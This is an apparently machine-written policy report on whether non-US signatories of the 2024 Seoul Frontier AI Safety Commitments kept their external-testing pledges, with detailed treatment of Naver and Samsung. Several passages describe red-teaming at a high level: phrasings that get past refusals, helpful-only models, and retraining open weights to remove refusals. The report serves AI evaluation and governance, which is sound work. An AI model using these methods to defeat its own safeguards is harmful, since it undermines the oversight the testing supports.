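# External Testing Pledges by AI Developers Outside the United States After the 2024 Seoul Summit

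## What the Seoul pledge was and who signed it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a set of voluntary pledges by companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had signed by then, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a document on how it would handle severe risks from its most capable models. Each also promised, among other things, that both its own staff and outsiders would test those models. Outside testing matters because without it the public has little more than the developer's own account of what a model can do. Nine of the twenty signatories have their headquarters outside the United States: Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax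 and 01.AI.

### Terms

The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. "General-purpose" means able to perform a wide variety of tasks, as the models behind chatbots can. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of the full text, shows that the signatories made commitments only for frontier models. A company whose models trail the leaders can therefore argue that the pledge doesn't cover them.

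A safety framework is a document a company publishes to explain how it will assess and respond to severe risks from its models, and which risks it will not accept. Most frameworks deal with catastrophes such as chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all.

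Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), red teams often search for inputs that bring out this behaviour, such as a phrasing that gets past a model's refusal. Either the developer's staff or outsiders can do this. Any testing by people who do not work for the developer is an external evaluation, whether they red-team the model or give it a fixed set of questions on, say, dangerous biology.

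Outside testers usually need the developer's cooperation, because the model is on the developer's computers and nobody else can reach it before release. An arranged test is one that the developer commissioned or gave access for. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers learned in training that largely determine its output. A university group with enough computing power can therefore run an uninvited test, meaning one done without asking the developer. Researchers can also run an uninvited test on a closed model once it is on sale.

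In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an audit of an AI system and from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass a compliance review, even if no outsider had tested its models.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models. Britain founded its institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it the UK AI Security Institute.

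### How outside testing became a public promise

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), referred to below as the original US group, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Their first commitment was to internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. The fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names biosecurity and cybersecurity as the main concerns, alongside wider effects on society.

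Eight more companies made the same promise on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). All were American except Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability, which is British.

The terms changed between the two rounds of White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, meaning better than GPT-4 or Claude 2. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, so a company well behind OpenAI still had to arrange outside testing whenever it surpassed its own best model. The Seoul text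 returned to an industry-wide threshold. For a company in Cohere's position, the older American promise therefore covers more models than the newer international one. Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked the White House commitments when the Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but also that the White House created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them.

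The British government then held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists several later non-US signatories as attendees, including Cohere, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. It does not list G42 or any of the three Chinese companies that later signed.

Far fewer companies took part in the second day's session on safety testing. Mistral AI was the only one from outside the United States; the others were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google with Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments present acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that external evaluations of frontier models built in their countries take place, both before and after deployment. Britain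 launched its AI Safety Institute as a contribution to that work. The companies recognised the importance of working with governments on tests, but the statement does not commit any of them to handing over a particular model by a particular date.

Press accounts describe something firmer, but they disagree on what it was. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* says four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to the British institute before release, and cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* says eight companies agreed to "deepen" access. By the time governments and companies met again in Seoul, there was already some doubt about whether such promises led to actual tests.

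Seven of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledge were from outside the United States, a larger share than in earlier groups. None of the seven companies in the first White House round was foreign, and after the second round two of the fifteen were. At the Bletchley testing session, one of the nine companies was foreign. The Seoul group was also the first of these to include companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

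### The twenty signatories

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the original sixteen signatories. Its official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on 7 February 2025 that added more organisations. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the four new signatories the same day.

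| Headquarters | Signed 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Eleven of the signatories are American and nine are from other countries. Seven of the American companies had signed the first round of White House commitments, and IBM and NVIDIA had joined in the second. The other two, xAI (Elon Musk's company) and Magic (a Californian firm that works on automating programming and research), had signed neither, so Seoul was their first formal pledge of this sort.

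The nine non-US signatories are very different organisations. Naver runs South Korea's leading web portal, and Samsung Electronics makes phones and chips as well as AI models. Abu Dhabi has two signatories, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute that built the Falcon language models. Cohere, Mistral AI and Zhipu are younger companies whose main business is language models. Zhipu has backing from Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi. MLex describes MiniMax as a developer of multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and of chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models.

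The pledge's signatories differed from the summit's participants. The UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes Tencent, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, none of which signed. Zhipu signed but is not on the list.

### The deadline

The signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates to 10 and 11 February 2025. The first sixteen signatories had almost nine months to do so. MiniMax, 01.AI, Magic and NVIDIA joined three days before the summit opened, so it would be somewhat unfair to judge them by what they had published by then.

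*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. As of December 2025, only twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

### Two other documents from the same summit

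Two other texts from Seoul are easy to confuse with the company commitments. One is the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the European Union, but no companies, agreed to on 21 May (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In it the leaders "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but do not endorse or enforce them. They do support efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes (UK government, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024).

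Canada, France and South Korea signed the declaration. China and the United Arab Emirates sent representatives to the summit but did not sign. The Emirates, but not China, joined a broader ministerial statement the next day. Five of the nine non-US companies that signed the pledge are therefore based in countries whose governments did not sign the declaration. This matters because the pledge names each company's home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, as a possible evaluator of models and as an adviser on risk thresholds.

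The other document is the Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May 2024. Fourteen companies joined it, and Cisco followed in August, according to the copy of *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) in "The World and Japan" Database. Cohere, Naver and Samsung Electronics signed both this and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Korean companies Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed only the Business Pledge, so a statement that one of them "signed in Seoul" does not refer to the safety commitments at issue here. The Business Pledge is mostly about innovation and sharing the benefits of AI. Under it, companies will consider the results of external evaluations, including those by AI safety institutes, "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline and does not require them to publish a safety framework.

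### Reactions in May 2024

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but added that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary rules were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements spoke for themselves.

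The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* that companies could break such promises without serious repercussions, that commercial pressure would tempt them to, and that binding law was necessary. A reader replied beneath the newsletter that this was too simple, because a company that drops a public commitment looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own employees, and may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. The reader added that in many industries voluntary rules have been the first step towards legal ones. This reply has some merit, but a company would face most of these consequences only if outsiders could tell that it had broken its word, and the Seoul text provides for no inspector or penalty.

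The companies said very little about outside testing in their press release statements. Only one company representative, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, mentioned working with external experts to make sure models are safe. Four of the non-US signatories supplied quotations. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of aligning AI with human values, and Kiril Evtimov of G42 spoke of "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute restated the institute's commitment to open-source models. Aidan Gomez of Cohere was pleased that attention had moved to what he called the most pressing concerns, including misinformation, data security and bias. These differ from the weapons and loss-of-control scenarios that most safety frameworks address.

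## How to tell whether the external testing pledge was kept

Only a few passages of the Seoul commitments concern testing by outsiders, and none specifies who should test a model, when, or how thoroughly. Whether a company kept the pledge therefore depends partly on how one reads the text.

### The clauses on outsiders

The clearest passage comes before the numbered paragraphs. In AGORA's copy, the signatories "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", the first of which is internal and external red-teaming of frontier models for "severe and novel threats". The list also includes encouraging outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Companies often do this through a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reports of flaws. A bounty can turn up serious problems, but it can't replace a test because nobody has to take up the offer.

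Under Paragraph I, companies will assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before deployment. They "should" also consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", from sources such as independent evaluators and home governments. "Should" makes this a weaker commitment than the risk assessment, which companies "will" carry out.

Under paragraph VII, companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share this information with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they will explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking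 whether the company follows it. Compliance reviews, which are separate from tests of a model, fall under the last of these. Homewood and colleagues report that G42 and Anthropic have promised to commission such reviews.

The signatories may change their approach to all eight paragraphs as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A company that stopped using outside testers would therefore have to explain publicly why it did so.

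### How the White House wording differs

The eight best practices on the Seoul list match, in the same order, the eight commitments that the original US group made in July 2023. In its press release, the UK government also names the American commitments among those the Seoul pledge builds on. But the drafters considerably shortened the wording found in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

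| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More powerful than any on the market at the time, such as GPT-4 | Equal to or better than the most advanced models |
| Outside testers | Independent experts in the relevant fields | "External" red-teamers, with no further description |
| Occasion | All major public releases of new models in scope | No occasion given for red-teaming; risk assessment before deployment |
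| Risks | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; control of physical systems; self-replication; bias and other social harms | "Severe and novel threats" |
| Publication | A report on each significant release, including results of adversarial testing | Transparency with exceptions, and an explanation of the part outsiders play |

The explicit promise to test before release comes from the fact sheet in AGORA's collection. The second round of commitments, which Cohere joined, retained the promise to test all major releases. But the companies agreed to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

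Even the July wording had gaps. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model. It was also unclear whether outsiders would test the version about to be released or an earlier one that might still change. The Seoul text is slightly clearer about the release decision. Outside results should inform the risk assessment, and under paragraph IV a company goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risks to be below its thresholds. Neither document specifies which version outsiders should test.

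### Two readings of the pledge

On a broad reading, the companies promised external testing. The argument runs as follows:

1. The signatories affirmed a commitment to implement a list of practices.
2. External red-teaming for severe threats is on that list, and the words "as appropriate" do not appear beside it.
3. A company that commits to implementing a practice promises to carry it out.
4. Each signatory therefore promised that outsiders would red-team its frontier models.

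*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts external evaluations among the Seoul commitments without arguing for this view.

On a narrow reading, the companies promised only an explanation:

1. The real commitments are the eight numbered paragraphs, and the sentence about best practices merely restates what companies already supported.
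2. Paragraph I concerns the use of results that already exist. A company can consider such results without ever commissioning a test.
3. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how outsiders take part "if at all". Those words would be pointless if outsiders had to take part.
4. A company that uses no outside testers therefore keeps the pledge, as long as it admits this.

The British government's press release gives the narrow reading some support. Its summary of what the companies agreed to covers frameworks, thresholds, governance and transparency, but does not mention external testing.

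The narrow argument is weakest in its claim about the best practices. The companies "also affirm" these practices, with no indication that they count for less than the numbered paragraphs. Eight of the nine non-US signatories had never joined the White House commitments, so they had no such earlier promise to restate. The point about "if at all" is stronger. The phrase may still be compatible with a duty to use outside red-teamers, since paragraph VIII covers three kinds of involvement and a company could have that duty even if nobody outside checks its framework. Still, drafters who wanted to guarantee outside tests would be unlikely to have chosen those words.

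On balance, the broad reading fits the text better, but the promise is weak under that reading because it sets no deadline or minimum depth for testing. It is fair to hold companies to outside testing for severe risks, and to record separately whether they at least explained what they did.

### Three ways out

The definition of frontier AI gives companies the easiest way to avoid the pledge. On a strict reading, only a handful of developers have a model that meets it at any time, and the threshold rises with every release by the leading developers. A new model that easily beats GPT-4, and so meets the White House's threshold of July 2023, may still fall short of the Seoul definition.

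On this strict view, many of the sixteen original signatories promised almost nothing on the day they signed. That would be odd, because the UK government presented them as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which suggests that it expected the pledge to apply to them. A looser view, which also counts models that come close to the leading ones, better explains why they signed, but it stretches the meaning of "match". The text gives no benchmark or date for the comparison, so it doesn't settle which view is right.

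A workable rule is to hold developers to their own claims. If a company advertises a model as broadly equal to the leading ones, it cannot later argue that the model was too weak for the pledge to apply. The claim has to be about general ability, because the definition concerns general-purpose models, so a good score on a single mathematics test is not enough. If the developer made no such claim, assessors have to rely on independent benchmark results.

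The words "as appropriate" also let a developer limit outside testing without breaking the pledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how some developers use such discretion. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023. By its account, the right kind of outside assessment depends on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold, where the company will deploy it, the expertise of the company's own staff and the risks at stake. For a model far from any threshold, it may be enough for outsiders to confirm selected parts of the developer's own work. The Forum adds that prescribed standards do not yet exist.

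These considerations are sensible, but the developer applies them to itself, and it usually estimates how far a model is from a threshold using the same tests that outsiders might want to check. In the Seoul text, the phrase qualifies the use of outside results in paragraph I but not the promise of red-teaming. A company that considers outside testing unnecessary for a model can give its reasons under paragraphs VII and VIII.

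The last loophole is that no inspector checks whether companies kept the pledge. Home governments may receive confidential details, but they have no duty to examine them or to publish a finding. After scoring the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues concluded that future pledges needed clear definitions and some mechanism for public verification. Without such a mechanism, each company can declare itself compliant, and anyone who disagrees has to build a case from public documents.

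### Five questions and four verdicts

Such a case can rest on five questions, each of which has some basis in the text.

| Question | Basis | What earns a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Was the model frontier AI? | Definition | The developer presented it as broadly equal to the leading models, or independent benchmarks put it there |
| Did outsiders test it for severe risks? | List of best practices | People from outside the company looked for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control |
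| Did the developer arrange the test? | The promise to "implement" the practices | The developer commissioned the test or gave the testers access |
| Did the test come before release, and did the developer take the results into account? | Paragraph I | The testers finished before launch, and the developer described what it did in response |
| Did the developer explain this publicly? | Paragraphs VII and VIII | The developer published who tested the model, for what, and broadly what they found |

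The words "for severe risks" exclude much outside testing, such as tests for bias or rude language, though these may be useful. Wang and colleagues gave eight of the sixteen companies they scored on the White House commitments credit for external red-teaming, but only two earned credit for red-teaming that covered the full range of risks.

The timing of outside testers' access matters because a risk assessment is meant to inform the decision to release a model. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers who first see a model after release cannot detect its dangers in time to influence that decision. These testers also have to work through the product's safeguards, which can hide what the model can do, and within usage limits that may leave them with too few results for reliable statistics.

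It is harder to establish that a developer took the results into account. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 179 findings by outside evaluators that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Some companies may have acted without announcing it. A fair standard is therefore that the developer must describe what it did with the results or, if it changed nothing, explain why.

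A company has *kept* the pledge if the answer to all five questions is yes. It has *partly kept* the pledge if it arranged an outside test of a frontier model for severe risks but fell short on timing, use of the results or public explanation. It has also only partly kept the pledge if it had one frontier model tested but released others without any outside test, since the pledge covers them all. Models released before the company signed do not count.

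The verdict is *not kept* if good evidence shows that the developer released a frontier model without arranging any outside test for severe risks. A company that openly admits this meets the narrow reading of the pledge and deserves some credit for candour, but it has still broken the promise to test.

*Cannot be told* is the right verdict when the public record contains too little to show whether a test took place. It is also right when all of a company's models were clearly behind the leading ones, because the company then had no occasion to keep or break the testing pledge. These situations are very different, so the verdict means little without the reason for it.

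### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence is a report that the evaluator wrote and published. It usually shows what the testers tried, which version of the model they had and what they found. However, the developer may have reviewed even such a report before publication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outsiders need its approval to publish results from the period before release (*AI Safety Index*, July 2026). METR published under those terms and stated that OpenAI's review had not altered its conclusions.

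The next-best evidence is a model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model, that names the outside evaluators. A named evaluator can contradict a false account, so inventing one outright is risky. A card that refers only to "external experts" is much weaker evidence because readers don't know whom to ask. The developer still chooses what to include. Google DeepMind, for instance, told the Institute that it has the final say over what its model cards include about outside tests.

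A company's reply to a survey is weaker evidence than a model card. It answers a precise question, but outsiders can rarely check it, and it may be unclear which model it concerns. For example, the Institute's questionnaire listed GLM-4.6 as the most capable model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), but the index applied the company's answer to GLM-5. A company's admission that it commissioned no outside tests is still fairly strong evidence, because companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate their outside testing and little motive to deny tests that took place.

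A promise in a safety framework shows what a company intended when it wrote the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. A sentence such as "we may engage external experts where useful" is consistent with engaging none. Even when a promise is firm, confirming that the test took place requires separate evidence.

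A company's silence about external testing is the weakest evidence of whether it kept the pledge. Silence counts against the company on transparency, which is part of the pledge, but it doesn't prove that no test took place. According to OpenAI, the British and American government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, and a smaller developer might have a similar arrangement with its own government. Such a hidden test becomes less likely the longer the silence lasts and the more the company publishes about its other safety work.

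### How independent the testers were and what they could see

Two companies can both have arranged an outside test and have learned very different amounts from it. The Future of Life Institute judges the independence of testers on four dimensions:

- Institutional affiliation concerns ties of ownership, governance or money between the tester and the developer.
- Methodological autonomy is the tester's freedom to choose what to test and how.
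- Access autonomy is the tester's freedom to use the model without the developer controlling each step.
- Publication freedom is the right to publish findings, including unwelcome ones.

A tester can do well on one measure, such as financial independence, and badly on another, such as openness about its findings. A firm that takes the developer's money may still design its own tests, and a government institute with no financial ties may keep everything it finds secret. Payment alone should not disqualify a test, because skilled testers need an income. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes safeguards such as requiring disclosure of financial relationships and setting standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

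Companies answering the Institute's survey describe testers' access on a five-step scale. At the lowest step, testers use the standard API, the interface any customer's software uses to send requests to the model, with the usual safety filters on. At the second, the developer turns the filters off. At the third, testers use a "helpful-only" or base model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. At the fourth, they can train the model further without safety checks on what they teach it. At the fifth, they can read and alter its weights or its internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs.

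A tester with the lowest level of access may ask a model for help with a dangerous virus and be refused. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked against that request, but it reveals little about whether the model has the knowledge or whether a more skilful attacker could extract it. A tester with deeper access can test these questions separately and is less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

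Charnock and colleagues also consider how much information and time testers get. At the lowest level of access in their scheme, testers can only query the model and know little about how the developer built it. At the highest, they can examine and retrain the model and have comprehensive information about it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some outside assessments last more than twenty working days.

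None of this appears in the Seoul text, so a brief test through the standard API can still count towards keeping the pledge, but it should carry less weight as evidence that the model is safe. It would also be unreasonable to demand perfection. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and consider the lowest to be the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible.

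### Why an uninvited test is not enough

Open-weight models make it harder to judge whether a developer kept the pledge, because anyone who downloads the weights has the highest level of access on the Institute's scale. A university group can study the activations, train the model to stop refusing requests, and publish whatever it finds. Such a group may be more independent than any contractor, and its work may produce at least as much knowledge as an arranged test.

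Tests that outsiders run on a model after downloading its weights don't show that the developer kept its pledge. The signatories promised to implement a practice, and a developer hasn't done that just because strangers chose to test its model. The results also come too late to prevent a dangerous release, since the developer can't take the weights back once people have copies. And downloading a model does not reveal what the developer knew about it. Brundage and colleagues call assessments from public products and information "valuable but insufficient", partly because such information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld its own bad results.

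Publishing a model's weights allows anyone to test it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Researchers may well ignore a lesser-known model or test it only for things other than severe risks. A developer might argue that publication still opens the model to more testers than a contract with a single firm would, and this argument has some merit, especially if the aim is public knowledge. The developer can earn some credit later by considering findings from tests it didn't commission when it assesses its next model, as paragraph I recommends.

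### An invented case

Suppose a fictional signatory called Tarn releases a model named Tarn 4 in March 2026. Tarn announces that the model matches the best American ones in coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but independent rankings put it slightly behind. Tarn 4 still counts as frontier AI because Tarn made a broad claim of equality.

The model card names two outside groups. A university laboratory checked the model's answers for gender bias in six languages, and a security firm spent eight days trying to obtain instructions for making toxins and breaking into computer networks. Only the firm's work concerned severe risks. Tarn, the developer, paid the firm and gave it access through the standard API, so Tarn did arrange an outside test of these risks. But the test was shallow, and the payment gave the firm a financial tie to Tarn.

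The outside firm finished testing two weeks before the launch, so the timing met the pledge. According to the model card, the firm got past the model's refusals several times, and its findings "informed our safety work". Tarn does not mention any particular change, so it is unclear what the company did with the results. It did disclose who tested the model, what they tested for and roughly what they found. Based on the model card, the verdict is "partly kept". It would be "kept" if Tarn had described how it strengthened its filters in response, and a report by the firm itself would make the verdict more certain.

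Suppose instead that Tarn tells a journalist that only its own staff tested the model for severe risks. Two months after the launch, a university group downloads the weights, removes the refusals through further training and publishes an alarming report about toxins. The verdict is still "not kept", even though the public now knows more about Tarn 4 than the firm's eight days of testing would have revealed. If Tarn had published nothing about testing and left the journalist's questions unanswered, the verdict would be "cannot be told", with a clear "no" on public explanation.

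## Naver, Samsung, G42 and Cohere: what their frameworks promised and what was tested

Naver, G42 and Cohere are the only non-US signatories whose safety frameworks METR includes among published policies on severe risks. Samsung has also published a framework, but METR mentions it separately. All four receive the verdict "cannot be told" on the testing pledge, but their records differ. An outside red-teaming firm names Cohere as a customer, G42 has promised yearly outside reviews, and Naver has rewritten its framework, moving it further from the risks the Seoul text covers.

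### Naver's two frameworks

Naver published its first framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing in Seoul. Its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two risks: loss of control, which the company defines as AI systems causing severe disempowerment of the human species, and misuse, for example to develop biochemical weapons.

To watch for loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It proposed using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, since larger systems usually perform better. It defined frontier AI as the most capable systems that exist now or will exist within a few years. It described the evaluation cycle for the tier below, "hyperscale AI", as "non-existent".

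Naver doesn't say which tier HyperCLOVA X, its family of language models, belongs to. Elsewhere in the document, it describes itself as the third company in the world to build a "hyperscale" model centred on a national language, in this case Korean. If the word has the same meaning in both places, the quarterly schedule did not apply to that model. But Naver may just mean "very large", so an assessor cannot tell from the text whether the framework ever required a quarterly evaluation.

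For misuse, Naver classifies systems by whether they serve a general or a special purpose and by how much they need safety guardrails. It will release a general-purpose system with little need for guardrails and then monitor it, but will hold back one with a greater need until it has added protections. It will offer a special-purpose system only to authorised users if the need is low, and will not release it if the need is high. These rules are fairly firm, and METR counts Naver among the nine companies that set conditions for halting a deployment. But Naver's own staff classify each system, and disputed cases go from an internal centre to a working group and then to the board or its risk committee.

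Naver's 2024 framework mentions outsiders mainly as research partners. The company worked with Seoul National University and KAIST, and drew on academic partnerships to build Korean-language test sets, some of which it made public. It also hoped to work closely with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Naver did not promise in the framework to show a model to anyone outside the company before release.

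Naver replaced the first version of its AI Safety Framework with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) on 7 July 2026. The new version differs in several ways that matter for the pledge.

| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, above all the most capable | Services, which may combine Naver's models with those of other companies |
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Threats to life and physical safety, economic harm, unjust discrimination |
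| Timing | Every three months for frontier AI, as a goal | Safety evaluations that continue after launch; an impact assessment before launch for high-impact services in sensitive fields |
| Outsiders | Research partners | Independent experts who give advice; research and policy partners |

Naver argues that the same model can pose different risks in different services, and that a single product now often runs on several models at once. This is a good reason to test services, since a shopping agent that can spend a customer's money may cause harm that testing the model alone would not reveal. But it doesn't justify ending model tests, because a model that can give instructions for making a toxin brings that capability to every service built on it. Naver no longer mentions weapons, though they could still fall under "life and physical safety", and it has dropped loss of control as a category.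 It has published its reasons for concentrating on services, as the Seoul text requires, but has not explained why it dropped loss of control.

The new version gives outsiders a slightly larger role. Naver now seeks advice from independent experts in its safety evaluations and important decisions, and it lists South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association as organisations it works with. However, advisers may not test the model themselves, and Naver doesn't say which tests, if any, either organisation runs. Naver says it shares its safety work through publications such as an "AI Safety Progress Report", which would be a natural place to name outside testers, but a search for that report by name found nothing.

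### Outside tests of Naver's models

The best-documented outside test of a Naver model took place in April 2024, at a public red-teaming event. More than a thousand people from technology, academia, manufacturing, finance and health took part, according to Naver (2024). They tried to provoke harmful answers from four Korean models: Naver's CLOVA X and models from SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru. They had about 20,000 conversations across seven subjects, including cyberattacks, disinformation, discrimination and ways to get around a model's refusals.

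Two of these subjects, cyberattacks and getting past refusals, are relevant to severe risks. But 20,000 conversations spread evenly over four models and seven subjects would give only about 700 per model on each subject, and most participants were not specialists in weapons or hacking. Such an event can reveal common failures, but it's not a good way to find out whether a model could help a skilled attacker. It also took place a month before Naver signed the Seoul commitments, so it does not count towards keeping them.

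That same month, Asia Economy's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported that Naver planned red-teaming by outside research groups, including academics, in addition to its internal red team's work. This would have come close to meeting the terms of the Seoul text. Neither of Naver's frameworks names a group that carried out the plan.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, would be another obvious tester. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in *AI Safety Research Director*, a January 2025 interview with Asia Economy, that the institute would work with Naver, LG AI Research and Kakao to develop a system for managing AI risks. He also said it would evaluate AI services but keep the results confidential. So, at least for that period, the lack of public information about tests of a Naver model is weak evidence that none took place.

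The institute later became more open. In December 2025 the science ministry published the results of its first safety evaluation, which tested Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The model scored better on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, which were both well over a year old by then. Kakao did not sign the Seoul commitments.

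By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), which cites the ministry. South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for developers to submit unreleased models for inspection. The only published result the ministry mentioned was still the one for Kakao's Kanana, and a web search found no published institute test of a Naver model.

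Money Today does not list the 42 models, so a Naver model may well be among them. If one is, the institute would have tested it only after release, and perhaps without Naver's help. That test could support a verdict of "partly kept" at best.

There is also some reason to ask how independent the institute is. On its website, where it uses the name AI Safety Research Institute, it says it plans to help Korean AI companies become competitive and expand abroad. That aim need not bias a test, but it gives the institute an interest in good results for the companies it examines.

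It is doubtful that Naver's models count as frontier AI. Naver claims to have built one of the first large models centred on a national language, but that claim concerns Korean, not general ability. There is no public evidence that an outsider has tested a Naver model for severe risks since May 2024, whether by arrangement or before release. Naver describes outsiders as partners and advisers, but it has neither named a tester nor said that it used none, an answer that the words "if at all" in the Seoul text allow for. The verdict is "cannot be told", with a "no" on public explanation.

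### Samsung's on-device framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks for severe risks and six signatories without one. It puts Samsung and IBM in neither group. It explains that IBM summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and notes only that Samsung has published an "on-device AI Safety Framework".

METR probably keeps it apart because it is for "on-device" models, which run on the phone or other product itself, not in a data centre. The device's memory and battery limit the model's size, so it is usually far weaker than the leading models. A framework for such models might deal sensibly with private data or offensive answers but offer little on weapons or loss of control.

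The Seoul commitments cover any frontier model a signatory develops, wherever it runs. If Samsung made only small on-device models, it would have had no frontier AI to test and could not have broken the testing pledge. Its framework covers on-device models, but that doesn't show that Samsung made no others. If Samsung trained a large model for data centres, the pledge would apply in full once that model matched the most advanced ones, even if the framework did not cover it.

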